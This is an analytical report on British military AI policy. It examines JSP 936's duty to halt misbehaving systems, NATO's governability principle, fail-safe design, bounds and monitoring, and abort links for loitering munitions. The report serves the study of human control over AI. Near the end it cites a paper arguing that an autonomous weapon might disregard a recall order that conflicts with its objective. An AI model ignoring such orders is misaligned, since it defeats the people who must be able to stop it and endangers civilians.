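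Developers may encounter the principles in a less detailed form. *The UK's AI Principles*, a training card that an ethics project produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, summarises Responsibility as clear accountability, ethical use and individual responsibility for deployment and outcomes, leaving out the "clearly defined means" of control. The card mentions human oversight under human-centricity but does not mention stopping or deactivating a system. It is a prompt for discussion and does not replace JSP 936, but a developer who relied on it would have no reason to connect the principles with deactivation.

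### NATO's governability principle and the Political Declaration

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. Four roughly match British ones: responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, and bias mitigation. The MOD covers the fifth, lawfulness, in a separate part of its policy. The sixth, governability, has no British counterpart. NATO's list also lacks an equivalent of Britain's human-centricity principle.

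Governability means that AI applications "will allow for" appropriate interaction between people and machines, the ability to notice and prevent unintended consequences, and the ability to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for instance by disengaging or deactivating it. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 lists the same six principles unchanged.

The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains a very similar provision, measure J. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023 that Britain was among the states that had endorsed the declaration.

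| | UK Responsibility principle | NATO governability | Political Declaration, measure J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key wording | "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" | "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" |
| Main verb | must | will | should |
| When it applies | throughout a system's life | when a system shows "unintended behaviour" | when a system shows "unintended behavior" |
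| Does a person have to do the stopping? | The control must be human | Not specified | Not specified |

NATO and the Declaration both mention disengagement and deactivation, which the British principles leave out, but neither text strictly requires them. NATO requires the ability to take steps and gives disengagement and deactivation as examples. The Declaration is looser. Under it, states should have "appropriate safeguards", such as the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating systems. An American description of the Declaration is firmer than the text, since it includes among the best practices that high-consequence systems be "capable of being deactivated" if they show unintended behaviour.

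That description appears in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023). Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration. They write that measure J applies to every military use of AI, including payroll and recruitment, and that safeguards should be stricter where the possible consequences are more serious. Safeguards may also operate at the design stage, which is close to the British preference for control across a system's life.

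Their example of a safeguard is a space rocket whose AI monitors the flight and destroys the rocket if something goes wrong. They favour this because the AI can react much faster than a person watching a screen. So a system could comply with measure J even if no human could stop it. The same seems true of governability, which requires appropriate human-machine interaction but does not specify that a human must deactivate the system.

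Suppose the radar-hunting munition develops a navigation fault and flies out of its permitted area. An on-board monitor detects this and crashes it into a field. The munition has deactivated itself after unintended behaviour, which would arguably satisfy both the NATO and US-led texts, even though it has no receiver and the officer who launched it doesn't know about the fault. A munition with neither a monitor nor a receiver would have trouble satisfying governability, but none of the British principles counts as directly against it.

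The refugees beside the radar are a different problem, because the munition is doing what its designers intended. The provision on disengagement and deactivation would not obviously apply. NATO's other requirement, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, would apply, since nobody intended to kill refugees. A sensor that recognises crowds might meet it. The MOD might also argue that a smaller search area and a shorter flight avoid such consequences well enough, although neither measure detects anything. The British wording about human judgement over outcomes suits this case better, because it is not limited to malfunctions and requires a person to do the judging. Adding governability to the British principles would mainly strengthen protection against systems that go wrong, and would do less to help an officer call off an attack by a weapon that is working properly.

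### What Britain's endorsement requires

There is a reasonable case that Britain has already accepted a duty to make its systems stoppable. In the 2021 strategy, NATO and its members, including Britain, "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop will accord with the six principles. The Declaration mostly sets out what states "should" do, but it ends with a list of things that endorsing states "will" do, the first of which is to implement the measures when developing, deploying or using military AI. Under the Declaration, states should also ensure that their military organisations adopt the measures.

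The MOD's statements support this case. At a January 2022 event, published as the Brookings Institution's *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), Michael Gibson of the MOD's AI policy unit promised "very significant alignment" between the forthcoming British principles and those of NATO and the United States. Minutes of the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023) describe the British principles as "going further" than NATO's, and JSP 936 calls them "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's. If the British principles meet and exceed the NATO standard, they must include the content of governability, and Responsibility is the only plausible place for it. On that view, a team should read the "means" of human control as normally including some way to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

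But "complementary" can also mean that each set supplies something the other lacks. A senior officer told the panel in July 2022 that "subtle divergencies" would exist between allies to reflect national requirements, with NATO's agreed guidance as a baseline. NATO also calls its principles a baseline and notes that some members have their own. A baseline is normally a minimum, so it is awkward for a member to leave out one of the six principles, though less so if each member may decide how its own rules meet the baseline.

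The stronger objection is that none of this is an instruction to a British project team. The Declaration is not legally binding and, as Steene and Jenks emphasise, adds nothing to states' obligations under international law. NATO's principles are a political commitment by governments. The sentence in JSP 936 about close alignment describes how two documents relate and contains no "must". In its 2024 submission to the UN, the UK Government states that its own ethical principles govern any British military use of AI.

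When British forces want to use AI that another country has developed, the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who is responsible for AI ethics assurance in their defence organisation, must be satisfied that it meets British policy. JSP 936 does not make NATO's principles part of that check, so an allied system that fell short of NATO's governability principle could still pass if the RAISO was content with the human control it allowed.

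The objection seems right about the duties of a project team. A team that builds a system with no means of deactivation has not breached JSP 936 just because NATO's principles call for one. The endorsements matter more for the government, which has told its allies that it will implement these measures and, under the Declaration, release appropriate information about how it does so. A member of Parliament could fairly ask the MOD how it implements measure J. The MOD would presumably rely on the passage in JSP 936 about halting unacceptable systems, since the five principles alone would not be a convincing reply.

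Governability could also reach project teams more slowly, through standards. JSP 936 requires organisations that develop AI capabilities to review the latest government and commercial standards, and to consider applying even the optional ones. When the MOD published the directive, NATO's Data and AI Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and the MOD said the results would inform later versions of JSP 936. If the NATO standard includes a test for deactivation, British teams would probably have to consider it, but they could decide against applying it unless the MOD wrote the test into its own rules.

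### Why Britain has no governability principle

The MOD does not appear to have explained publicly why it left governability out. The policy statement, Part 1 of JSP 936 and the published minutes of the panel's 2021 meetings, parts of which the MOD has redacted, give no reason. Timing may have played a part. On 7 October 2021 the MOD had nearly final principles and planned to publish them in the week of 18 October, the same week in which NATO's defence ministers released theirs (Paganini, 2021, *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*). But the MOD did not publish its policy until the following June, so it had almost eight months to add a sixth principle. As a member of NATO, Britain presumably knew NATO's text in advance.

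Ekelhof's doubt about whether control is relevant outside weapons is the closest thing to a reason in the minutes, although nothing shows that it persuaded the MOD. It is a weak reason for leaving out governability. People may not want close control over software that sorts invoices, but they will want to be able to turn it off, which is usually easy. Requiring that all kinds of AI can be deactivated is easier than requiring that people can control each decision. NATO and the states behind the Declaration apply their provisions to all military AI, apparently without difficulty.

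The MOD's general dislike of uniform limits set in advance may explain more, since a requirement that every system allow for deactivation would be such a limit. This is an inference from the rest of the policy, and officials may simply have thought that the Responsibility principle already covered deactivation.

By December 2025 the MOD was considering a refresh of its policy on responsible AI. Minutes of the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2025) record a suggestion that the new document emphasise how well British principles work alongside NATO's, in keeping with a defence review that put NATO first. Members also wanted more emphasis on ways for humans to disagree with the machine. Neither suggestion mentions governability, but adding a governability principle modelled on NATO's would be one way to act on both.

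## The duty in JSP 936 to halt a system that goes wrong

Paragraph 91 of JSP 936 is the nearest thing to a stop rule in British policy on military AI. In it, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) requires a halt to the deployment or development of any AI system that presents unacceptable ethical risks. Risks are unacceptable when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. The halt must happen "in a safe manner" and last until people can manage the risks well enough. In an example, the MOD adds that a system in operation that behaves outside its acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level".

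Intended harm to an enemy presumably does not trigger the duty to halt a system, because the MOD would otherwise have to halt every weapon that worked as intended. The directive also distinguishes harmful effects from a system's intended military effects elsewhere. A missile that destroys the right tank therefore does not trigger the duty, while one that hits an ambulance has caused severe harm. Civilian deaths that a commander foresees in an otherwise lawful attack are harder to classify, because they are severe but unintended.

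The directive is less clear on how the duty about bounds relates to the three conditions. Because the MOD offers the duty as an example, a team could argue that a breach matters only if one of the conditions also holds. Suppose a model that forecasts a base's food needs has an error limit of 10 per cent and is wrong by 12 per cent. Nobody is about to come to serious harm, so on this reading the base could keep using the model. On a stricter reading, the breach alone means that the base must stop. The stricter reading seems better, since the sentence has its own "if" and "must". The MOD also says that bounds include ethical ones, which implies that a purely technical breach counts too. The stricter reading is also easier to apply, because a team can check an error against a set limit, while the directive does not define "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic".

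### Who may order a halt, and how soon

The MOD does not say who must carry out either duty. In neighbouring paragraphs it makes senior leaders responsible for reviewing ethical risks, and RAISOs responsible for making sure someone manages the trade-offs with operational effectiveness. But a RAISO is unlikely to be the person who orders a halt. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the RAISOs' first year, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical" and leaves most risks to be managed locally.

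General safety policy is more definite. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety risk assessment and safe systems of work* (2023) makes the "commander, manager or accountable person" responsible for controlling risk in the workplace. It also requires a fresh assessment during an activity if circumstances change in a way that could make injury more likely. A local commander therefore seems most likely to order a halt, though this is an inference from rules that the MOD did not write for AI.

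JSP 936 appears to let an operator halt a system alone. It binds end users of any rank, and paragraph 91 does not specify who must act, so it arguably applies to everyone. A corporal who sees a robotic vehicle driving towards an occupied tent would surely comply with the directive by pressing the stop button, and might breach it by waiting for permission. However, the duty about bounds arises when a system "is found to be" misbehaving, which suggests that somebody must first make a finding. The directive also requires a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to discuss potential problems with an AI system, but it contains no protection for an operator who switches one off and turns out to be wrong.

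Some training material goes further. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), a King's College London team won the contract to create an AI ethics training tool for developers. One of the tool's cards, *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, recommends "activation and deactivation protocols" and operators with the authority and ability to act quickly. Another, *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, describes operators as "empowered to intervene" when a system leaves acceptable ethical bounds, which is close to the wording of paragraph 91. The cards cannot add to the directive, but they show that specialists who worked closely with the MOD saw deactivation as an ordinary part of human control.

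Paragraph 91 sets no deadline for halting a system. If an impact is imminent, the halt has to come before it, possibly within seconds. A system that has merely drifted outside its bounds might keep running until the end of a shift or the next weekly meeting without anyone clearly breaching the rule.

### Halting safely in combat

A footnote in JSP 936 defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", a definition taken from a defence standard. By that definition, a halt is unsafe if it would itself do intolerable harm. For example, if a ship's automatic defences started treating a friendly helicopter as a threat while real missiles were approaching, cutting the power would save the helicopter but might lose the ship. The crew could instead tighten the limits on automatic fire, and take the whole system out of use once the attack was over.

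This seems a fair reading of "in a safe manner", but a commander could stretch it. If turning off a faulty system always leaves the force a little more exposed, there may never be a safe moment to do it during a campaign. The phrase describes how a halt must happen and does not let the commander choose whether to halt. So the ship's captain may delay the full withdrawal while the missiles keep coming, but may not delay it for the rest of the deployment just because the system is useful.

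The MOD's safety policy, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), places very high risks in an "unacceptable region" that only exceptional circumstances can justify, namely actual or imminent combat or the saving of a life. Paragraph 91 of JSP 936 has no exception for combat. The MOD defines unacceptable AI risks by the three conditions, so if severe harm is actually occurring, the risk is unacceptable however useful the system may be. A commander might still argue that a risk that would be unacceptable on a training area is acceptable under fire, but this definition makes that argument difficult.

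JSP 936 also asks staff to resolve discrepancies between rule books without undermining the aim of dependable AI, which favours paragraph 91 over the exception for combat. But two paragraphs later the Ministry of Defence accepts that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness and military requirements, and it does not exclude the risks in paragraph 91. A commander who kept a dangerous system running in battle could therefore cite the passage on trade-offs, although the argument would be weaker once the harm was plain.

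### An off-switch or an order

Paragraph 91 can reasonably be read as requiring teams to build in a means of shutdown, because nobody can fulfil a duty to halt a system that cannot be halted. JSP 936 applies to designers as well as users, from the concept stage onwards, so a team that builds a robotic vehicle with no means of stopping it can foresee that the Army will be unable to comply if the vehicle heads for a crowd. The word "imminent" supports this reading, because a committee could not act in time to prevent an impact four seconds away. The directive also demands meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and the training card *What is the difference between "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human control"?* lists "intervention capability" among the key aspects of such control.

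The wording of the paragraph suggests that the duty falls on the organisation and does not require the system to have a means of shutdown. The paragraph says that "deployment or development" must stop, and both are activities of an organisation. A manager halts development by telling engineers to stop work. The MOD's example ends in a review, which could take days or weeks, and taking equipment "out of use" normally means withdrawing it from service. When the MOD wants a particular kind of safeguard, it asks for one, as it does with measures that constrain a system's behaviour, which may limit where, when or how the system works. It could have required a means of shutdown in the same way.

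On balance, paragraph 91 requires an organisational decision and whatever means are needed to carry it out. For most AI, staff can simply close the software, leave the vehicle in its shed or stop launching the drone. The paragraph implies a need for an off-switch only where a system runs long enough to do serious harm and ordinary measures would come too late. A vehicle that patrols a camp all night is a likely example. Even then, a critic of the design could cite no explicit requirement for an off-switch, and the team could reply that a fence makes serious harm too unlikely to need one.

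The RAF could not always fulfil the duty with the radar-hunting munition that has no receiver. If one munition attacks the wrong target, the RAF must stop launching the others until it has reviewed them. But if refugees gather beside the radar during a search, a significant negative impact is imminent and nobody can comply, because the munition cannot receive an order to stop. The RAF might say that it halted "deployment" when it stopped further launches. That would be a plausible use of the word, but the munition already in flight would still endanger the refugees.

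### Risk ratings and the "appropriate level"

The MOD does not explain which level is "appropriate" for reviewing a withdrawn system. The best clue is Table 1 of JSP 936, which sets out who must approve an AI system. Each use of AI must have an overall ethical risk rating that combines the severity and likelihood of possible harm.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior MOD official, or exceptionally ministers |
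| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the committees on joint requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The Top Level Budget (TLB), a major MOD organisation such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

These approvals are separate from the ordinary financial ones. Software that costs far less than the spending thresholds may still have to go to ministers if its ethical risk is high enough.

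The names of the ratings can mislead because the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Risk Assessment*, guidance for a general safety form, uses the same five words for severity alone and puts likelihood on a separate scale. An outcome that is "critical" but very unlikely on that form might therefore receive a lower rating under JSP 936. The unpublished ethics toolkit was designed to map onto the approval levels, but it seems to use other words, since the Ministry of Defence described its scores to the ethics panel as medium, high and very high. Paragraph 91 uses "significant" and "catastrophic", which are not ratings in Table 1. A "critical" rating does not automatically trigger a halt, and a system rated "minor" might still have to be halted if it unexpectedly causes severe harm.

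The level of approval depends on residual risk, the risk that remains when the controls are working as intended. Suppose a delivery drone would pose a severe risk if it flew freely over a crowded camp. The team confines it to a route around the edge and assigns it a supervisor, which reduces the rating to moderate, so the Army can approve it without going to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary. This is reasonable as long as the controls work, but if the drone starts to leave its route, one of them has failed and the true risk may be nearer to severe.

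For this reason, the reviewer should probably come from the level that matches the new risk, which may be higher than the level that approved the system. JSP 936 requires a fresh ethical assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest a different risk profile, and that assessment could produce a higher rating. Ministry of Defence safety policy supports the same approach, since it requires staff to pass a risk up the chain of command if it exceeds their authority or if they are unsure whether the controls are adequate. If the official who approved the drone also reviewed it, they could be judging a risk they had no power to accept.

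Newer documents only partly help. Whittaker reports that the Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners contains escalation routes between development teams, programme owners, RAISOs and their organisations, but its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development. The MOD has also reorganised, and its 2026 safety policy divides defence into four top-level areas. Table 1 still assigns moderate and minor risks to TLBs, so staff have to work out which new body now makes the decision.

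The MOD requires projects that use AI for "kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, to be referred to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), which makes the ministry's AI policy. The same sentence covers novel and contentious applications and ends with the condition "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether this condition applies to weapons or only to the other projects in the sentence. If it applies to weapons, a munition whose controls reduce its rating to moderate need not go to the DAU. The training card *How can the MOD AI Principles help me* describes referral for kinetic uses without mentioning a threshold. In either case, the MOD does not state that the DAU must be told about a weapon's withdrawal or take part in the review. A reviewer would be wise to involve it, particularly if other services use the same weapon.

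### A recogniser with too many false alarms

Suppose an Army unit uses an image recogniser to find armoured vehicles in drone pictures. The Army approved it on condition that it raise no more than 5 false alarms per 1,000 pictures. The unit takes 10,000 pictures a day, so its analysts expect at most 50 false alarms. One Monday they count 200, or 20 per 1,000. Each false alarm takes three minutes to check, so the analysts need ten hours of work instead of the expected maximum of two and a half.

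Staff have to notice a fault before they can halt the system, and JSP 936 requires them to monitor performance at an appropriate rate. It does not specify how many pictures they must check or how sure they must be. A full day's count leaves little room for doubt. If the unit had checked only 200 pictures and found 4 false alarms, the rate would be the same, but a recogniser performing exactly at its limit would produce at least 4 in about one sample in fifty. The directive permits a careful unit to check more pictures before withdrawing the recogniser, and a cautious one to withdraw it at once and check afterwards.

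Next, someone has to decide whether paragraph 91 applies. On the stricter reading it does, because 20 is more than 5. On the more lenient reading, it depends on how the alarms are used. If analysts check each one before anyone acts, the main harm is tiredness and delay. If the alarms go straight to a team that selects targets, a false one could lead to an attack on a farmer's lorry, and a significant negative impact may well be imminent. The MOD does not specify who decides, but it would probably be the unit's commander, advised by the chief analyst.

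The commander orders the recogniser out of use. An administrator can disable it in a minute, but the unit still needs to find armoured vehicles. Checking all 10,000 daily pictures by eye, at five seconds each, takes about 14 hours, so a safe withdrawal might require more analysts. The MOD does not specify how long the unit may keep using the faulty recogniser until those analysts arrive, or whether the unit may leave the software running in the background, with nobody relying on its alarms, to collect evidence for the review.

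Other units may have the same recogniser, and the directive does not state whether they must stop using it too. They all have reason to stop if the fault comes from an update to the model, but not if it comes from a new camera on this unit's drones. Nobody is likely to know the cause on the first day, and warning every unit would take very little effort.

Reviewers then reassess the recogniser's risk, which was originally rated moderate on the assumption of 5 false alarms per 1,000 and a human check. If they still consider the risk moderate, the Army can handle the matter itself or delegate it. If they now consider it major, the review probably belongs at the defence level. Paragraph 91 does not set a deadline for the review, list the evidence reviewers need, or require them to be independent of the unit or the developer.

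Suppose engineers trace the fault to new camera software, which sharpens shadows until they look like gun barrels, and retrain the model on pictures from the updated camera. JSP 936 is much more specific about this stage. After an update, testing must cover both old and new behaviour, because retraining can make the model worse at something it previously did well. For example, a version that raises only 4 false alarms per 1,000 but misses twice as many real tanks as before would be a poor repair. Users must also take part in testing after retraining.

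The reviewers could instead raise the limit to 20. The directive does not forbid this, provided that the new target is clear and the evidence for it matches the risk. The change might be sensible if the original figure was arbitrary and the analysts can cope. But it allows a system to return to use with its fault uncorrected, and the MOD does not require anyone senior to the reviewers to agree.

Finally, the unit starts using the recogniser again. Read literally, the duty about bounds ends once a review has taken place, whatever the reviewers find, which cannot be the intention. If one of the three conditions still holds, the general duty would keep the system out of use until people can manage the risk. But nothing explicitly requires a signature before a system returns to use. The natural solution would be a new approval at the level Table 1 assigns to the system's current rating.

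### How easily a team could avoid the duty

The tailoring rule in paragraphs 17 and 18 of JSP 936 applies to requirements that an AI application cannot meet. A team might invoke it for the testing rules, since it can be very hard to trace how a neural network meets a detailed specification. It is much harder to invoke for withdrawal, because almost any organisation can stop using almost any system, even if doing so is inconvenient. The strongest case for tailoring the withdrawal requirement is a munition already in flight.

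A team that tailors the directive is also still subject to the duty, because it must manage the additional risk through the activities in Section 3, which contains paragraph 91. So if the munition's team obtained an exemption from halting it in flight, and the munition then began to hit the wrong targets, the team would still have to stop further launches. The weakness is that neither tailoring paragraph names a person who must approve the departure.

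Older systems are a larger gap. The Ministry of Defence says only that they "should" align with the directive, even when a team is adapting them to a new purpose. A recogniser that the Army bought years ago may also have no agreed limit on false alarms, so nobody could show that 20 per 1,000 is outside its bounds. The unit would have to rely on the three conditions and on someone's opinion that the harm is significant or severe. The unit could close most of this gap by agreeing a limit now.

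The cover note calls JSP 936 an "ideal end state", but this weakens the duty to halt a system less than the phrase suggests. The MOD was allowing for missing tools, and taking a system out of use requires no special tool. The risk toolkit makes it easier to choose the right level of review. The MOD was still refining the toolkit in September 2024, but by October 2025 it described it as already developed. Organisations therefore have less excuse to cite missing guidance now than when the directive appeared.

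The cover note's advice on where to begin may do more harm. It tells organisations to draw up an implementation plan and suggests ethical risk assessments and training as possible priorities, but does not mention procedures for halting a system. An organisation could follow that advice and still have no written instructions on whom an analyst should call when the false alarms reach 20 per 1,000.

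## The limits, failure behaviour and monitoring that JSP 936 requires

The duty to halt a system applies only once something has gone badly wrong or is about to. Most of JSP 936 concerns earlier decisions, such as where a system may operate, how it responds to something unfamiliar and how closely people monitor it. These controls can serve much of the same purpose as a stop function. The table lists the main ones in roughly the order they apply to a project.

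| Control (paragraph of JSP 936) | Force | Effect on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Record where people are involved and who is accountable (58) | Must | Only reduces the need to stop, by exposing gaps |
| Analyse how people and AI divide the work (125) | Must | May lead a team to let a person intervene |
| Constrain or bound the system's behaviour (75) | Must | Reduces the need to stop; some bounds make the machine stop itself |
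| Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the operational design domain (171) | Must | Can make the machine stop itself |
| Consider options such as fail safe and fail operational (209) | Must consider, but free to choose | Fail safe makes the machine stop itself; fail operational keeps it working |
| Monitor the environment and the AI's performance (179 and 180) | Must | Tells a person when to intervene |
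| Train users in unusual cases and in reverting to other ways of working (129) | "Essential" | Prepares a person to intervene |

A team could do everything in the table and still build a weapon that nobody can stop after launch.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Paragraph 58 mainly requires a record. A natural place for it is the "system card" in the Defence AI Centre's handbook, which Whittaker describes as a single source of truth about a system's risks and environment. A card would comply with the paragraph if it stated that an officer sets the area and the time limit, and that nobody can intervene after launch.

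The analysis in paragraph 125, which covers how work is divided between people and machines, is more demanding. Take a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. People or the munition must choose the area, detect vehicles, decide which are military, commit to the dive and watch for a reason to break it off. If an operator does the last job, she needs a video picture, a radio link and enough time to use them. If the munition does it, its software must recognise a reason to break off, which is harder than recognising a tank. The Ministry of Defence also wants the analysis to explain how people help to keep the system safe and resilient, and to supply evidence for safety cases and legal reviews, which may expose a careless division of work.

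A team can easily assign an operator a task on paper that no operator could perform in time. JSP 936 obliges teams to involve users in developing and testing a system, but does not specifically require a test of whether users can stop it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) describes a similar gap in the United States. The paper follows a hypothetical AI targeting programme through the Pentagon's route for buying software and finds no fixed point at which anyone must verify that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before the programme enters its execution phase.

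### Bounds on area, time and function

Under paragraph 75, a team must constrain or bound the system's behaviour, and the bounds may be geospatial, temporal or functional. For the loitering munition, these could be a search box four kilometres square, a 20-minute timer and a rule against attacking anything without tracks. The MOD says bounds allow a team to quantify the risks better. For example, an engineer needs to know the size of the box and the length of the search to make a useful estimate of how many civilian vehicles the munition will meet.

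Whether a limit stops the munition depends on what happens when the munition reaches it. A timer that crashes the munition into open ground after 20 minutes stops it. A search box also stops it if the munition shuts down on leaving the box, but not if the box only rules out targets outside it. The rule about tracks never stops the munition, though it should reduce mistakes. None of the three lets an operator intervene.

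Bounds can also fail. A search box depends on navigation, so an enemy who feeds the munition false satellite signals could shift its estimated position by a kilometre and make it search the wrong area. A timer is more robust because it does not depend on navigation. Paragraph 75 also does not require the machine to enforce the bound. A written instruction not to launch within five kilometres of a town would arguably count as a "measure", but it works only if the crew reads the map correctly.

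### What the defence standards add

JSP 936 calls on two UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) standards where appropriate. Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), covers whole systems. Defence Standard 00-055, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), covers software and programmable hardware. Standard 00-056 takes effect through contracts, so it binds the company that builds the munition, not the unit that launches it. Its 2023 issue changed every "should" to "shall", although the MOD can still tailor the requirements when it invites tenders or signs a contract.

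Under 00-056, a contractor has to choose a combination of safeguards in a set order of preference. The order is eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls, administrative controls such as procedures, protective equipment and, last, monitoring that allows someone to correct a problem. An instruction about towns is an administrative control, so the contractor ought to prefer a boundary that the munition itself enforces. An abort link is harder to place because the receiver is engineered, but it achieves nothing unless a person is watching, notices the mistake and acts. Safeguards that depend on people in this way come low in the order. To this extent, ordinary safety engineering supports the MOD's willingness to rely on preset limits.

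The same standard also contains what may be the best argument in British rules for fitting an abort link anyway. The UK Ministry of Defence undertakes to reduce every identified risk to life until it is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". In general, a team may leave out a further safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A team that has set a small operating area and a short time limit must therefore still consider whether a receiver for abort commands would reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost.

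It is less certain that this reasoning applies to people near a target. The standard defines an accident as an event that causes unintended harm by killing or injuring a person. Read literally, that covers harm to a civilian driver whose van the munition misclassified as an armoured vehicle. But the MOD bases the standard on an employer's duty of care to its staff, the public and the environment, and may regard targeting mistakes as a matter for the law of armed conflict instead.

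Some of the standard's detailed clauses are more useful for stopping a system than their wording suggests. A contractor has to consider the "undesired impact of normal functions", which covers a munition that correctly attacks a tank while a bus is passing. NATO's wording on disengagement, by contrast, applies to unintended behaviour. The contractor must also look for observable signs of failure that could trigger a safeguard. For instance, if the munition's two navigation sensors disagreed by more than 200 metres, the software could break off the search or alert the operator. If the team treats the abort link as a safety function, it must set a minimum reliability for the link, such as no more than one failure in a hundred attempts. However, the clauses on safety engineering and in-service support do not explicitly require every system to have a stop function.

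The UK Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions, lists the six safety objectives of Standard 00-055. These require a supplier, for example, to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour and to address the safety consequences of software that adapts, but none of them mentions stopping the software.

The code describes rigorous development as the only viable way to reduce hazards from software bugs. Testing alone is not enough, because most programs are too complex to test completely. This is a problem for machine learning, where JSP 936 relies heavily on testing. If the uncertainty about a system is too great, paragraph 206 forbids the team to adopt AI. Where the MOD accepts some uncertainty, dangerous errors may remain after launch, and the bounds or a person will have to catch them.

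### Fail safe and fail operational

Every system that works outdoors will sometimes leave its operational design domain, perhaps because of fog or enemy jamming. Paragraph 78 requires the team to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs outside the design that the team can reasonably expect. Paragraph 171 also requires the team to demonstrate safe behaviour when the AI receives inputs from outside the domain. No team can test everything a munition was not designed for, so this requirement presumably also covers only inputs the team can reasonably expect.

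The MOD does not specify what counts as safe behaviour. A munition whose camera ices over could stop itself by abandoning its search and crashing in a field. It could also climb above the cloud and wait, or alert an operator. A reconnaissance drone might fly home. All of these could satisfy paragraph 171, but only alerting an operator involves a person.

Paragraph 209 of JSP 936 requires "careful consideration" of how a system behaves when it fails. It gives "fail safe" and "fail operational" as options but doesn't define them. In ordinary engineering usage, a fail-safe system moves to a harmless state after a fault, as a railway signal does when it loses power and turns red. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. Designers give an airliner's flight controls back-up computers for this purpose, because an aircraft in flight has no harmless state to move to.

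During a missile attack, a sensor in a warship's automatic defences might begin to give inconsistent readings. If the defences fail safe, they stop firing and will not hit a friendly aircraft, but the ship is undefended when the next missile arrives. If they fail operational, they keep firing using the remaining sensors and are more likely to hit the wrong target. A captain might reasonably want the defences to fail safe in harbour and fail operational during an attack. Designers could let the crew select the behaviour in advance, or have the defences operate within tighter limits after a fault. *The UK's AI Principles* encourages teams to consider both dangers through its questions for new projects, which cover how a system might fail and the likely impact of not using it.

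Fail operational design can also make it harder for a person to shut the system down. Engineers often achieve it with a back-up computer that takes over when the main one stops responding. Without a separate stop signal, the back-up cannot distinguish a crash from an operator switching the main computer off, and it will start up in either case.

A lost radio link poses a dilemma for the design of a loitering munition. If the munition abandons its attack whenever the link drops, an enemy with a cheap jammer can defeat every munition in range. If it continues, the operator can't abort the attack while the link is jammed. As a compromise, the munition could circle without attacking for 30 seconds and resume only if the link returns, but an enemy could still prevent the attack by leaving the jammer on. The MOD mentions hostile action as a likely reason for systems to leave their design domain,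 so a team that overlooked jamming would struggle to show careful consideration. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues, without reporting a test, that a weapon might even disregard a recall order that conflicts with its objective. Flight termination, the deliberate ending of an uncrewed aircraft's flight, falls under separate safety rules.

### Monitoring in use and training to do without the AI

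Once a system is in service, staff must monitor both its operating environment (paragraph 179) and its performance (paragraph 180). For a unit that uses an image recogniser, monitoring the environment might show that snow has fallen and the pictures no longer resemble those in the tests. Monitoring performance might show that the recogniser is missing more tanks even though the weather has not changed. Under both paragraphs, how often staff monitor depends on the context, which is sensible because a ship's defences need continuous checking and a model that forecasts demand for spare parts does not.

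CSIS points out that the MOD has not yet turned the duty to monitor "at an appropriate rate" into specific contract terms. A supplier that has not agreed to provide performance logs may not do so. Standard 00-056 partly addresses this where a contract includes in-service support, because the contractor must collect and analyse safety data, including human errors. The MOD also notes that when a system operates remotely, it may not be obvious whether an incident has occurred, which makes automated logging vital.

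This is a particular problem for loitering munitions. A munition that destroys itself on impact also destroys its records, so the unit may never learn what was hit unless the munition transmitted pictures on the way down. The duty to monitor performance is therefore a reason to fit a transmitter. For anyone to abort the attack, the munition would also need a receiver, which is easier to add once it carries a radio.

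Paragraphs 179 and 180 do not set out what staff should do about a bad result, so staff have to rely on the duty to take a misbehaving system out of use. One training card, *What do we mean by "across the entire lifecycle"?*, is clearer, because its description of monitoring includes reporting malfunctions and acting on the information. Paragraph 180 does say that when AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert "should" carry out additional checks on its output. Such checks could prevent harm, since an analyst who examines each report of a suspected tank before it reaches the gunners can catch a mistake, but the directive only recommends them.

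In paragraph 129, the MOD calls it "essential" that training include the unusual cases that make people revert to other ways of working. JSP 936 defines "must" and "should" but not "essential". The natural reading is that a team cannot leave this training out. An official who wanted to save money could point out that the MOD did not write "must" here, but that would be a weak argument because paragraph 185 makes it compulsory for all staff to receive appropriate training and supervision until they are competent.

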